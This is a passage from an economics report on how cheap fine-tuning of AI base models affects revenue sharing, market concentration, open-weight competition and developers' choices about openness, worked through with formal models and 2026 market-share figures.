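The base developer also benefits from competition between fine-tuners. If only one fine-tuner sold to the 100 customers and added its own markup, the price with free tuning would be 75 instead of 50. Only 25 people would buy, and the base developer's income would halve to 1,250. Economists call this stacking of two markups double marginalisation. *Downstream AI products benefit (and suffer) from access to upstream AI* (Cen, Hopkins and colleagues, 2023) points out that competition between the firms building on a base model spares users the second markup, even if few companies supply base models. It also warns that a dominant base developer could use its prices to squeeze those firms' profits. In this example the fine-tuners have no profits to squeeze, because competition has already driven their prices down to cost.

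### Bargaining over the revenue

When there is one firm on each side, the outcome depends on how they bargain. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Games*, model this as a game between a base developer and a fine-tuner who will share the revenue from one product. The game has three steps:

1. They agree on the base developer's share of the revenue, *δ*, a number between 0 and 1. The fine-tuner will get the rest.
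2. The base developer builds a model with performance *α₀*, at a cost of *c₀α₀²*.
3. The fine-tuner raises the performance to *α₁*, at a cost of *c₁(α₁ − α₀)²*.

Revenue equals final performance. If the base developer brings performance to 21, the fine-tuner raises it to 25, and the base developer's share *δ* is 80%, the base developer receives 20 and the fine-tuner 5. Each then subtracts its own costs, which are quadratic, so each further improvement costs more than the last. If they cannot agree on a share, there is no product and both get nothing.

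The solution works backwards from the last step. The fine-tuner keeps improving the product until its share of one more unit of revenue no longer covers the cost of that unit, which happens when it has added *(1 − δ)/(2c₁)*. By the same reasoning the base developer stops at *δ/(2c₀)*. The final performance is therefore

*α₁ = δ/(2c₀) + (1 − δ)/(2c₁)*

When the base developer gets a larger share of the revenue, it works harder and the fine-tuner works less. Even a base developer with all the bargaining power may want to give the fine-tuner some of the revenue, since a fine-tuner with no share would do nothing to improve the model.

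Laufer and colleagues compare several ways of choosing *δ*. One lets the base developer set it to maximise its own profit. The egalitarian solution makes the worse-off firm as well off as possible, which here means equal profits. The joint-profit solution maximises the two firms' combined profit, as a single owner of both would. They propose the egalitarian and joint-profit solutions as ways firms ought to share, and do not claim that real firms follow them. The table shows the results when fine-tuning is cheaper than base development, with *c₀* fixed at 1.

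| How they set *δ* | Formula for *δ* | *δ* at *c₁* = 0.1 | *δ* as *c₁* → 0 | Base developer's profit at *c₁* = 1 | Base developer's profit at *c₁* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base developer dictates | *c₀/(2c₀ − c₁)* | 0.53 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 1.32 |
| Egalitarian | *[2c₀ − c₁ − √(c₀² − c₀c₁ + c₁²)] / [3(c₀ − c₁)]* | 0.35 | 1/3 | 0.19 | 1.17 |
| Joint profit | *c₁/(c₀ + c₁)* | 0.09 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.42 |

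When *c₁* is close to zero, almost all the performance comes from fine-tuning, and the amount of fine-tuning is proportional to the fine-tuner's share of revenue, *1 − δ*. The base developer's income is then proportional to *δ(1 − δ)*, which is largest when *δ* is one half. The egalitarian solution gives both firms equal profits, so the fine-tuner must receive two thirds of the revenue because its costs use up half of what it receives. Joint profit is highest when nearly all the revenue goes to the firm that can improve the product more cheaply.

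As fine-tuning gets cheaper, base developers' profit rises in every row. Their share falls, but the total grows by more than enough to make up for it. Even under joint profit maximisation, where the share goes to zero, the base developer's profit more than doubles between *c₁* = 1 and *c₁* = 0.1.

Laufer and colleagues also consider a base developer that supplies fine-tuners in many separate fields. Some fine-tuners improve the model before selling it, some sell it as it is, and others stay out because no version would be profitable. Cheaper fine-tuning can bring some of those who stayed out into the market, which is another case of the complement effect. The base developer pays for its model once and collects a share in each field, so for any given *δ*, it has ten times the incentive to improve the model with ten equal fields as with one. Safety can also be analyzed this way, as something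 each firm pays for, which bears on who keeps a modified model safe.

### When fine-tuning can only add so much

The result depends on what a low *c₁* means. In this model, fine-tuning can add any amount of performance, and *c₁* only determines how much that costs. With an equal split of revenue, the fine-tuner adds 2.5 units when *c₁* is 0.1, 25 units when it is 0.01 and 250 when it is 0.001. The base developer adds 0.25 in each case. As *c₁* falls to zero, the product improves without limit and the base developer's contribution becomes a negligible part of its performance.

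Behavioural fine-tuning, by contrast, is cheap because the job is small. It can fix the tone or layout of a model's answers for very little money, but once those are right, there is nothing more to gain from fixing them. Gains in skill can level off too, as Olmo 3's did in school mathematics. Better base models tend to stay better after fine-tuning, so the base model still matters.

The result changes if there is a ceiling on how much performance fine-tuning can add. Suppose the ceiling is 0.5 units and *c₀* is still 1. A base developer that dictates terms only has to leave the fine-tuner enough revenue to make adding the full 0.5 units worthwhile. This is 10% of revenue when *c₁* is 0.1 and 1% when it is 0.01, so as fine-tuning becomes free, the base developer's share approaches 1, instead of 1/2 without the ceiling. Under joint profit maximisation, its share also approaches 1 instead of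 0, because the fine-tuner will add the 0.5 units for a very small share and only the base developer still needs an incentive. The egalitarian share approaches about 0.55 instead of 1/3.

The version with a ceiling fits behavioural fine-tuning better. The original fits cases where a fine-tuner can keep improving the product by spending more, as Cursor did with Composer 2, but that kind of fine-tuning is not cheap.

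### When fine-tuners compete

The bargaining model assumes that each fine-tuner has no competitors in its field. *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation* (Qian, Mehra and Liu, 2025) instead studies one base developer and two fine-tuners that compete for the same customers. Its example is legal assistants, for which Harvey and Thomson Reuters both fine-tuned OpenAI's models.

The base developer hosts everything and first sets one fee per unit of training data and another per use of the tuned model. Each of the two fine-tuners then decides how much data to train on, and each unit of data raises its product's quality by one unit. After seeing each other's quality, they set their prices. Customers respond to each product's price and quality, and to how it compares with its rival.

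Training on an amount of data *V* costs the base developer *c_F V²* for computing and the fine-tuner *c_V V²* for preparing the data. The fine-tuner's cost can be large. Thomson Reuters reportedly spent 4,000 hours refining 30,000 legal questions for fine-tuning.

Qian and colleagues find that as computing gets cheaper (*c_F* falls), the base developer's profit always rises, and so does consumer surplus, the value customers receive beyond what they pay. The fine-tuners' profits fall until *c_F* drops below a certain threshold, then rise.

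The threshold depends on how strongly the fine-tuners compete and on the cost of preparing data. The next table shows the model's solution for one simple case, where the base model's quality is 0 and *c_V* and the two parameters for price and quality competition are all 1. The threshold in this case is about 2.7.

| | *c_F* = 10 | *c_F* = 2.7 | *c_F* = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee per unit of training data | 0.272 | 0.201 | 0.006 |
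| Fee per use | 0.501 | 0.503 | 0.507 |
| Data used by each fine-tuner | 0.028 | 0.079 | 0.218 |
| Each fine-tuner's profit | 0.0533 | 0.0517 | 0.0634 |
| Base developer's profit | 0.352 | 0.384 | 0.474 |
| Consumer surplus | 0.124 | 0.148 | 0.225 |

When computing is expensive, the fee for fine-tuning is high and each fine-tuner trains on very little data, so a lower fee saves it very little. But the lower fee also makes it cheaper for each firm to try to outdo the other on quality, so both prepare and train on more data and end up level again. As their products improve, customers use them more, and the base developer collects more in usage fees. Once the fine-tuners are training on a lot of data, each further cut in the fee saves them more, and eventually these savings outweigh what they spend on competing.

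In this case the fine-tuners' loss is small and temporary. Their profits fall by 3% before they recover, and finish 19% higher than at the start. The base developer's profits rise by 35% and consumer surplus by 82%. Tougher competition can make the fine-tuners' loss permanent. With the quality-competition parameter at 2 and *c_V* at 1.5, each fine-tuner earns about 0.048 when computing is free, but would earn 0.056 if computing were so expensive that neither fine-tuned.

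Government subsidies lower costs in the same way. Beijing pays up to 30% of some firms' computing costs and Shenzhen up to 50%. In the model, subsidies always help the base developer and customers, but reduce fine-tuners' profits if computing is expensive enough. Qian and colleagues' formal result is that customers can gain more than the subsidy costs the public only when computing and data preparation are fairly cheap. In their policy discussion, they nevertheless recommend subsidies for fields such as healthcare, where data preparation is expensive. That recommendation looks like a mistake, and the formal result is the safer guide.

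### Why the two models disagree

Cheaper fine-tuning raises the fine-tuner's profits in Laufer and colleagues' model, but it can lower fine-tuners' profits in Qian and colleagues' model. The main reason is that fine-tuners compete with each other in the second model. When both of its competition parameters are zero, each fine-tuner has its own customers, and cheaper computing always raises the fine-tuners' profits, even though the base developer still sets both fees.

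The models also differ on which costs fall. Laufer and colleagues' *c₁* covers everything the fine-tuner spends, so fine-tuning becomes free as *c₁* approaches zero. Qian and colleagues reduce only the cost of computing, and the fine-tuner still has to pay to prepare its data. This is closer to current conditions, where expert time costs far more than computing. The data cost also keeps the amount of fine-tuning in their model finite when computing is free.

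But their model has no ceiling on quality. If it had one, a lower fee would not lead the fine-tuners to train on more data once both had reached it. The base developer would then have no reason to share further savings on computing, so it would keep them all, and neither the fine-tuners nor their customers would gain. With a ceiling, both models favour a base developer that can set the terms.

That power depends on having no close rival. Qian and colleagues assume a single base developer, which also runs the servers and can therefore charge for every training job and every use. A fine-tuner that downloads an open-weight model pays neither fee. If such a model is nearly as good, the base developer cannot charge much more than the extra value its own model provides, as with the limit of 40 in the earlier example. Most of the saving from cheaper fine-tuning then goes to customers or to fine-tuners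 with something unique to offer.

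## Whether cheap fine-tuning concentrates the supply of base models

A base developer can charge a high fee only if fine-tuners have few good alternatives. That depends partly on concentration, the degree to which a few firms supply most of a market. Cheap fine-tuning could raise or lower concentration. It lets one base model serve many trades, so fewer base models may be enough, but it also makes switching between base models easier.

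### Measuring concentration

The usual measure is the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. Take each firm's market share in percent, square it, and add up the squares:

*HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²*

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index measures market concentration by adding the squares of firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal firms score 1,000. Squaring gives large firms extra weight, so three firms with shares of 60%, 20% and 20% score 4,400, while three equal firms score 3,333. Under the merger guidelines that US antitrust agencies issued in 2023, a market that scores above 1,800 is highly concentrated.

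The score depends on which layer of the industry is measured. Suppose 40 legal assistants each have 2.5% of the market. Each contributes 6.25 to the score, for a total of 250, which indicates a very competitive market. If all 40 are fine-tuned versions of the same base model, the base layer scores 10,000. A law firm that dislikes its assistant can switch to any of 39 others, but all of them are exposed to a price rise or a fault in the base model.

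The early generative AI market was more concentrated when measured by base developer than by seller. Korinek and Vipra (2024), in *Concentrating Intelligence*, report that at the end of 2023 OpenAI took 39% of spending on generative AI and Microsoft took 30%. As separate sellers, they add 2,421 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. But Microsoft's products ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 models, and assigning both shares to OpenAI as the base developer adds 4,761 points.

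### Why few firms make leading base models

Korinek and Vipra divide the costs of a base model into a large fixed cost for pretraining, a much smaller fixed cost for adapting it to each field, and a low cost for each use. The average cost therefore falls as more people use the model, which economists call economies of scale. There are also economies of scope, because one general model can serve law, medicine and programming more cheaply than three separate models could.

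Fixed costs limit how many firms a market can support. Suppose customers together pay $12 billion a year more than it costs to run the models, and keeping up with the leaders costs each developer $1 billion a year. Twelve equal developers can break even. If the cost of keeping up triples while the $12 billion stays the same, only four can. Korinek and Vipra cite an estimate that spending on computing for leading models had roughly tripled every year. They thought this was increasingly pushing the market towards natural monopoly, where one firm can supply everyone more cheaply than several can. They also expected the market to grow, but could not say whether it would grow faster than these costs.

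Businesses' annual spending on using AI has since grown to $177 billion, according to Menlo Ventures' *2026: The State of Enterprise AI* (2026). Yue's (岳, 2026) *全球企业AI支出达1768亿美元*, an article on Menlo's findings, gives the 2025 figure as $33 billion. In the simple example, fivefold growth would make room for many more developers. Instead, the combined share of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google rose from 50% to 69%. A likely reason is that the leaders spend their extra revenue on better models, so the cost of keeping up rises with the size of the market. Menlo estimates that spending on developing models is now $102.5 billion a year.

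Concentration can also come from tipping, where a firm's lead helps it gain more customers until it has most of the market. Korinek and Vipra compare AI with the digital platforms of the early 2000s, many of which competed fiercely for years before one or two firms dominated. Some of the causes of tipping are weaker in AI. A ChatGPT user gains little when somebody else signs up, whereas a social network gets better when one's friends join. Users do generate training data, though Korinek and Vipra did not think this was the main source of quality in 2024. That may be changing. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that closed labs could pull ahead by running reinforcement learning directly on user feedback. AI also has its own feedback loop, since a lab with a better internal model can use it to build the next one faster.

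A market with few firms can still be competitive if newcomers can enter it, a property known as contestability. Korinek and Vipra gave the example of Elon Musk's xAI, which reached the top three of a popular ranking within 17 months of its founding. By November 2024, 16 labs had passed the original GPT-4, and observers thought that prices barely covered running costs. Those conditions no longer hold. OpenAI lost its early lead, as one would expect in a contestable market, but another strong leader replaced it. Anthropic's share was too small to list separately at the end of 2023. By September 2026 it received 55% of what businesses spent on access to language models.

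Azoulay, Krieger and Nagaraj, in *Old Moats for New Models*, expected concentration from the start. They argued that patents and secrecy would not keep rivals out for long, but that control of "complementary assets" would. These are the things besides an invention that a firm needs to profit from it, such as chips or private data. They expected newcomers to end up making applications, as happened with smartphones.

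Azoulay and colleagues also considered the opposite view, that cheap fine-tuning would protect competition. A leaked Google memo of May 2023, titled "We have no moat, and neither does OpenAI", argued that small developers would beat the big labs because the cost of improving open models was falling so quickly. Azoulay and colleagues replied that know-how had rarely protected technology companies. Competitors understood the technology behind Google's search engine throughout its rise, for example. They hoped instead that a "rogue" giant, by which they meant Meta, would give models away for its own reasons, but they doubted that Meta would keep doing so. Their doubt was reasonable, since Meta's Llama now accounts for 7% of US businesses' spending on open-weight models and Chinese models for 89%, but several Chinese firms now give models away instead.

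### How cheap fine-tuning could leave fewer base models

Suppose ten professions each need a model. Building a specialised one from scratch costs 100 per profession, or 1,000 in total. Building a general base model costs 300. If adapting it costs 50 per profession, the total is 800, which is only slightly cheaper. If adapting it costs 5 per profession, the total is 350, and specialised models can hardly compete. The general model's developer can then spread its fixed cost over all ten professions and spend some of the revenue on building a better model.

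This shows why professions would share base models, but not why they would all share the same one. If adaptation costs 5, two rival general models would cost 650 in total, still well below 1,000.

A general model also makes its developer a competitor in every profession at once. If ten specialised developers of equal size each monopolise one profession, the overall index is 1,000 and the index within each profession is 10,000. If three general models replace them and split every profession equally, the overall index rises to 3,333, but the index within each profession falls to 3,333. Lawyers, for example, then have three suppliers instead of one. A rise in the overall index alone is therefore weak evidence that customers have lost out.

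The fixed cost also depends on how good the model has to be. A hospital that wants its letters laid out correctly may need nothing better than Olmo 3, which was cheap to train. High fixed costs protect the makers of the best models. These costs matter a lot in programming, where buyers pay for the best, and much less in behavioural fine-tuning.

### How it could leave more

Cheap fine-tuning could lower concentration by making it easier to switch base models. If a fine-tuner can repeat its training run on a rival's model for a few hundred dollars, a base developer that raises its prices will lose business. A fine-tuner can also use several base models at once. According to HaystackID's *DoorDash AI inquiry turns model selection into a governance test*, the food delivery company DoorDash has an AI code reviewer that sends easier work to Moonshot's open-weight Kimi K2.6 and harder work to Anthropic's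 Claude Fable 5. DoorDash says this pairing performed better and cost less than its previous set-up, which used only Anthropic's models.

A fine-tuner that switches base models still has to repeat its tests, though. DoorDash told congressional investigators that it could move most of its uses of Chinese models almost immediately, but that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Cheaper training would do little to shorten that delay.

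Easy switching can even increase concentration. If every customer can switch for free and one base model is slightly better value than the rest, everyone should choose it, and the Herfindahl-Hirschman index would stay at its maximum of 10,000 until something better appears. Low switching costs would then shorten the time a model leads the market without reducing its market share during that time.

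Real customers differ too much for that. OpenRouter is a marketplace where software can reach many models through one connection, so switching models is about as easy there as anywhere. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that in the first week of December 2025 the most popular model, Grok 4.1 Fast, processed 652 billion of 5.4 trillion tokens, or 12%. By August 2026, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), eight of the ten most-used models on OpenRouter had open weights. People who expect to switch are more likely to use such a marketplace, so its traffic probably understates how much other customers stay with one model.

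Good open-weight models also limit what a closed developer can charge, as in the earlier example of a product worth 100. But somebody has to pay to pretrain these models, and competition between hosting companies leaves little money for that.

The supply of free models therefore depends on developers that have other reasons to release them or other sources of money. The chairmen of the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026) say that leading Chinese developers are making heavy losses and are supported by state funds and subsidised computing. Some of these developers' newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements. Mozilla recorded the first increase in an open model's list price in August 2026, when DeepSeek raised its charge for output by a factor of 2.3 to 4.6.

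None of this affects weights that people have already downloaded. If Chinese developers stopped releasing models, those weights would still cap prices, but the cap would weaken each time the closed models improved.

### Market shares in 2026

The next table applies the index to recent figures. The first three rows come from Yue's report of Menlo's research, which draws on a survey of nearly 400 US business decision-makers. The last row uses a smaller survey, in which 162 businesses named their main platform for building AI agents (Marshall, 2026, *69% of enterprises that install OpenAI's agent platform make it primary*). The ranges allow for firms whose shares the surveys do not give.

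| What the shares measure | Date | Largest shares | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spending on access to models through an API (a connection for software) | 2025 | Anthropic 40%, OpenAI 27%, Google 21% | 2,800–2,900 |
| The same | September 2026 | Anthropic 55%, OpenAI 31%, Google 9% | About 4,100 |
| Spending on open-weight models | September 2026 | Moonshot 61%, DeepSeek 15%, Zhipu 11%, Meta 7%, Alibaba 3% | About 4,100 |
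| Choice of main agent platform | August 2026 | OpenAI 33%, Google 24%, Anthropic 11% | 1,800–2,100 |

Menlo calls itself a partner of Anthropic, so it has an interest in figures that put Anthropic first. But a rise of more than 1,000 points in a year is too large for a moderate bias in the survey to fully explain.

Cheap fine-tuning is probably not the cause. OpenAI gained share in the year it closed self-serve fine-tuning to new customers. Anthropic gained the most, although businesses that wanted to fine-tune Claude had to go through Amazon. Google still offered fine-tuning for Gemini, but its share fell by more than half. These are only three companies over one year, but the pattern would probably be different if customers chose closed models for their adaptability. Deedy Das, a partner at Menlo, says most of the money is going to the most capable models.

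The index is just as high for open-weight models, which give fine-tuners the most freedom. Interconnects called adoption of open models in 2025 "brutally concentrated", even though they had many more competing developers than closed models, which had four serious suppliers. But the same score implies less pricing power here, because anyone may download a leading open-weight model and several companies can host it. Moonshot's 61% is a share of spending that may include payments to other hosts of its models. If Moonshot raised its prices, as a firm with 61% of a closed market could, customers could keep using the weights they have and pay another company to run them.

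Spending also understates how much people use open models. Their share of US businesses' tokens rose from 11% to 19% in a year, while their share of spending fell from 6% to 4%. Open models cost an average of $0.13 per million tokens and closed ones $0.70, which accounts for the whole difference between the token and spending shares. Spending is useful for estimating a base developer's income, but token use better reflects how widely its model's tendencies and faults spread.

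Application markets can also be concentrated. *Enterprise coding spending reached $34 billion this year* (Rojas, 2026) reports that two companies receive 70% of what businesses spend on AI coding tools, which gives a Herfindahl-Hirschman index of at least 2,450. Anthropic and OpenAI sell both coding tools and the underlying models. Korinek and Vipra worried about such vertical integration because a base developer that also sells applications has a reason to treat rival applications badly.

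### How far open-weight models trail

The price cap only works if open-weight models are good enough. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far they lag behind closed models. For each major open-weight model, he counted the days from when a publicly available closed model first reached the same score on an index of model performance to when the open model's weights became public.

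| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

These five models show no clear trend. The gap also grows between releases. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when its weights came out in November 2026 and 93 days behind by 3 December, because time had passed and no better open model had replaced it. On that day it scored 337, against 368 for the leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2.

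The research group Epoch AI uses a different index and finds an average gap of four months since January 2026. But *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on tests with public questions and eight to ten months on tests with private ones. Developers can train towards a public test, deliberately or not, so private tests are probably a better guide to how a model will do on a fine-tuner's own work. Raschka adds that closed labs may have reached the same scores earlier with unreleased models. Such models do not affect prices yet, but they may help their developers build the next ones.

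A delay of a few months matters more for some tasks than for others. Mozilla, which promotes open models, reports that they match or beat closed ones at building websites. On professional knowledge work, Claude Fable 5 leads Kimi K3 by 92 Elo points, so it should win about 63% of direct comparisons. The gap is wider for finding several facts in a very long document, where Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 89% and DeepSeek's V4-Pro scored 41%.

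Closed models cost over five times as much per token as open models on average and still take nearly all the spending, so customers cannot regard open models as close substitutes for their most valuable work. TechRadar's *Anthropic becomes the 'Apple of AI'* (2026) reports that Anthropic earned more than any competitor in July despite charging higher prices. Open models do seem to cap prices for easier jobs, such as those DoorDash sends to Kimi. Setting the tone or format of a model's answers is usually one of these jobs, so a business that wants only behavioural fine-tuning has more suppliers to choose from than the API figures suggest.

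Running an open model can be difficult even when fine-tuning it is cheap. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 27% complained of the cost of infrastructure or computing, 26% of security, privacy or compliance, and 18% of fine-tuning, while 17% said that open models did not perform well enough. Open models were also 12 percentage points less likely than closed ones to reach production. Making fine-tuning even cheaper would therefore remove only one of several reasons for staying with a closed model.

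### American businesses on Chinese base models

Many US companies have nevertheless chosen open-weight models, most of them Chinese. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, summarises the House chairmen's explanation that the models are cheap, work well and are easy for businesses to customise. Cheap fine-tuning is a way to do that customisation, and it seems to have helped new suppliers win customers from established ones.

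The home rental company Airbnb, for example, runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the US, and one of them powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day with guests and hosts. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), neither Airbnb nor DoorDash has paid a Chinese developer anything. Their use therefore adds nothing to Alibaba's or Moonshot's revenue, and an index based on developers' revenue would not count it.

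Downloads are another imperfect measure, since many people download models they never use. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) cites the report's figure that Chinese models made up 41% of downloads from the main public library over the previous year. The best American open-weight model came tenth in the ranking the committees consulted. Amazon has since released Ergo, which Raschka puts about three months behind the best Chinese model.

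The chairmen warn of dependence and compare the situation with Huawei's telephone equipment, which Congress later set up a $5 billion programme to replace. Both chairmen are Republicans arguing for an American alternative, and they chose the three companies they studied as illustrations. DoorDash's own answers partly contradict this warning. It had put 25 Chinese model families into significant use and could drop most of them quickly, so it was not tied to one supplier.

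The chairmen have a better argument if one measures concentration by country. Chinese developers compete with one another, but they answer to the same government, which has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to their most advanced models. Such a restriction would cut off new versions for all foreign users at once, though Airbnb could keep running the ones it has. Treating the Chinese developers as one supplier raises the index for spending on open-weight models from about 4,100 to about 8,000.

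### When many products share one flaw

Besides its effect on price, concentration matters because a flaw in one base model can spread to many products. The House chairmen say that a business can download a model, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, all of which carry the original's training and behaviour. This is too sweeping, because fine-tuning is meant to change behaviour, but a fine-tuner normally changes only the behaviour it has thought to change. The report cites researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics. A company that tunes such a model to follow its house style would have no reason to test for that flaw, which could well remain.

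Suppose each of the 40 legal assistants has a 1% chance of developing a serious flaw in a given year. If they are built on 40 unrelated base models, there is a 33% chance that at least one fails and almost no chance that all do. If they share one base model and inherit its flaws, there is a 1% chance that all 40 fail together and a 99% chance that none do. The expected number of failures is 0.4 in both cases, but with a shared base model, failures occur in fewer years and affect all 40 assistants at once. That is worse if the courts or the law firms can cope with one faulty assistant but not with 40.

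Fine-tuning will remove some flaws by accident, so fewer than 40 would fail in practice. It can also expose weaknesses the products share. Nadaf found that the harmful persona behind emergent misalignment was present in the model before any bad training, so others who fine-tune that model may run into the same problem.

A shared base model also has advantages, because more users are likely to find a flaw sooner and one correction can serve every product. With downloaded weights, however, each fine-tuner has to hear about the problem, get the new version, and repeat its training and tests. A fine-tuner may not know it is affected if its supplier did not name the base model, as Cursor at first did not. The House chairmen propose an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product, which would at least let buyers check whether a newly discovered flaw affects them.

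Using several base models, as DoorDash does, protects against flaws that only one of them has, but it may protect less than one would expect from the number of developers. Developers often train their models on the answers of other models, a practice called distillation, and US agencies believe that six leading Chinese developers did this on an industrial scale with American models. A flaw that shows up in those answers could pass from one company's model to another's, so two base models that count as competitors in the index could fail in the same way.

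## Why a base developer allows or refuses modification

Fine-tuners can adapt a model only as far as its base developer allows. The developer can publish the model's weights, offer hosted fine-tuning, or allow only prompting, which lets customers give the model instructions but not change its weights.

Many developers use more than one of these approaches. Meta published Llama's weights through 2025, but launched Muse Spark in April 2026 without releasing its weights. OpenAI keeps its leading models closed, but in August 2025 it released the gpt-oss models, which anyone may download and modify. Xu and colleagues treat such choices as commercial decisions that depend on a developer's competitors and the future business it expects. Safety and liability can also be reasons to restrict access.

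### Openness now and a rival later

The November 2026 revision of Xu and colleagues' paper follows one fine-tuner through two periods. In the first, only one base developer, the incumbent, has a model to offer. It sets a fee per use, *w₁*, and a level of openness, *η₁*, which covers everything that makes its model easier to adapt, from good documentation to downloadable weights. The fine-tuner then chooses the quality of its product, *Q₁*. Customers use the product in proportion to its quality, so *Q₁* also measures use. Reaching that quality costs the fine-tuner

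*C₁ = cQ₁² / (1 + η₁)*

where *c* sets the general cost of fine-tuning. An openness of 1 therefore halves the cost.

In the second period an entrant offers a rival base model, and the fine-tuner can stay or switch. Its costs are then

*Stay: C₂ = cQ₂² / [(1 + kQ₁)(1 + η₂)]*

*Switch: C₂ = cQ₂² / [(1 + η₁)(1 + η_E)]*

where *η₂* and *η_E* are the two developers' openness in the second period. The number *k* measures how much the fine-tuner learns from using the incumbent's model, such as where it tends to fail and which tests catch the failures. That experience makes staying cheaper. The incumbent's earlier openness, *η₁*, makes switching cheaper, because the fine-tuner can reuse published tools and configurations with the rival's model.

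There is no third period, so neither developer has a reason to limit openness in the second. Both choose the maximum openness and charge the low fee, so those terms cancel out. The fine-tuner stays if *kQ₁* is at least *η₁*, that is, if its experience is worth at least as much as what the incumbent gave away.

Suppose the fine-tuner earns *θ* = 5 per use, *c* is 1, *k* is 0.2, the incumbent can charge a high fee of 2.5 or a low fee of 0.5, and openness can go up to 1.5. The fine-tuner's most profitable quality is

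*Q₁ = (1 + η₁)(θ − w₁) / (2c)*

At the high fee, this comes to 1.25(1 + *η₁*). The fine-tuner stays if 0.2 times that amount is at least *η₁*, which requires openness, *η₁*, to be at most 0.33. At the low fee, the fine-tuner uses the model more and learns more, so the incumbent can raise openness to 0.82 without losing the fine-tuner.

That leaves the incumbent three strategies worth considering. Under Harvest, it charges the high fee with full openness, earns as much as possible now, and lets the fine-tuner leave. Under Defend, it charges the high fee but restricts openness just enough to keep the fine-tuner. Under Dominate, it keeps the fine-tuner by charging a low fee, which allows more openness. The next table applies Xu and colleagues' formulas to the example, first with *c* = 1 and then with fine-tuning a fifth cheaper.

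| Strategy | First-period fee | Openness, *c* = 1 | Incumbent's profit, *c* = 1 | Openness, *c* = 0.8 | Incumbent's profit, *c* = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harvest | 2.5 | 1.50 | 7.81 | 1.50 | 9.77 |
| Defend | 2.5 | 0.33 | 7.92 | 0.45 | 10.80 |
| Dominate | 0.5 | 0.82 | 7.16 | 1.29 | 11.25 |

When *c* is 1, the incumbent does slightly better with Defend than with Harvest, so it limits openness. When *c* falls to 0.8, it does best with Dominate, cutting its fee from 2.5 to 0.5 and raising its openness from 0.33 to 1.29. Cheaper fine-tuning leads to more use, which builds experience that discourages the fine-tuner from switching, so the incumbent can charge less and be more open.

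### Why the model cannot describe free fine-tuning

It is tempting to continue this down to a cost of zero, but the mathematics does not allow it. Xu and colleagues assume that *k* stays below a limit, which in this example is

*k < 2cη_max / [(1 + η_max)(θ − w_L)]*

where *η_max* is the maximum openness and *w_L* the low fee. With the numbers above, the limit is 0.267 when *c* is 1 and 0.213 when *c* is 0.8. It shrinks to zero along with *c*. If *k* stays at 0.2, the analysis stops applying once *c* falls to 0.75. At that point the incumbent could keep the fine-tuner at the low fee even with full openness, and the conflict that the analysis is about would disappear.

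Behavioural fine-tuning might not follow this pattern, because this model, like Laufer and colleagues' bargaining model, puts no ceiling on quality. If there is a ceiling, the cost of reaching it falls towards zero on any base model. Experience then saves the fine-tuner almost nothing, so the fine-tuner will choose whichever developer charges less.

Testing could still be a constraint. Xu and colleagues' cost parameter, *c*, covers evaluation and integration as well as training, and evaluation and integration remain expensive. Their case with *c* at 0.8 is therefore a better guide to the present than their case with *c* at zero, even for firms whose training runs cost a few dollars.

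### When forced openness lowers welfare

If a law required full openness in the first period, the incumbent could no longer keep the fine-tuner, so it would charge the high fee while it could. An incumbent that had already chosen Harvest would change nothing. One that had chosen Defend would charge the same fee as before but open up, which helps the fine-tuner in both periods. In the example with *k* = 0.2 and *c* = 1, total welfare (the profits of both developers and the fine-tuner, plus consumer surplus) would rise from 56 to 154.

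The law can do harm when the incumbent would have chosen Dominate, because it removes the incumbent's reason to charge a low fee. At *k* = 0.26 without the law, the incumbent charges 0.5 and sets its openness at 1.41, which is already close to the maximum. With the law it charges 2.5, and first-period welfare falls from 29.6 to 16.6. In the second period the fine-tuner switches to an entrant whose model is now cheaper to adapt, and welfare rises from 129.1 to 137.5. Total welfare over the two periods falls by about 3%. Xu and colleagues call this an openness trap.

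With these numbers, the trap exists only in the narrow range of *k* between 0.257 and 0.267. The loss stays below 9%, while the gain under Defend is far larger. Other numbers would give a different range, but the example hardly supports a general case against openness rules. The disclosure duties in the EU AI Act and California's SB 53 also require much less than full openness, and some of the information goes only to regulators or to firms that build on the model.

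### What a critic would reject

The trap depends on the incumbent being able to raise its fee after opening up completely. That is plausible if openness means better documentation for a hosted model, but much less so if it means publishing the weights, because other companies could then host the same model for less. Xu and colleagues take Alibaba as their reference case because it releases Qwen models and sells hosting for them, but it cannot stop others from hosting them too. A law that forced developers to publish weights would probably hold fees down.

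Such a law could also do harm because a developer that cannot charge for its model may decide not to train the next one. The analysis leaves this out by assuming that both base models already exist and that their quality does not depend on what their developers expect to earn. This effect is a better argument against compulsory openness than the trap, but it needs evidence on how much developers would cut back.

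The fine-tuner is also oddly short-sighted, because it chooses its effort to maximise profit in the current period and ignores how experience with one base model will affect its choices in the next. A company like DoorDash, which has used dozens of model families, does think about this. Some of what it learns on one model, such as how to write a good test, should also help with another. In an extension where part of the experience carries over, the incumbent finds it harder to keep the fine-tuner, and the trap can disappear. The trap can also disappear if the incumbent's openness helps the rival less.

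Finally, the two base models are equally capable. Businesses have been moving their spending to the most capable models, so a difference in quality may matter more than both openness and experience for the most demanding work.

### Doing the adaptation in-house, and subsidising it

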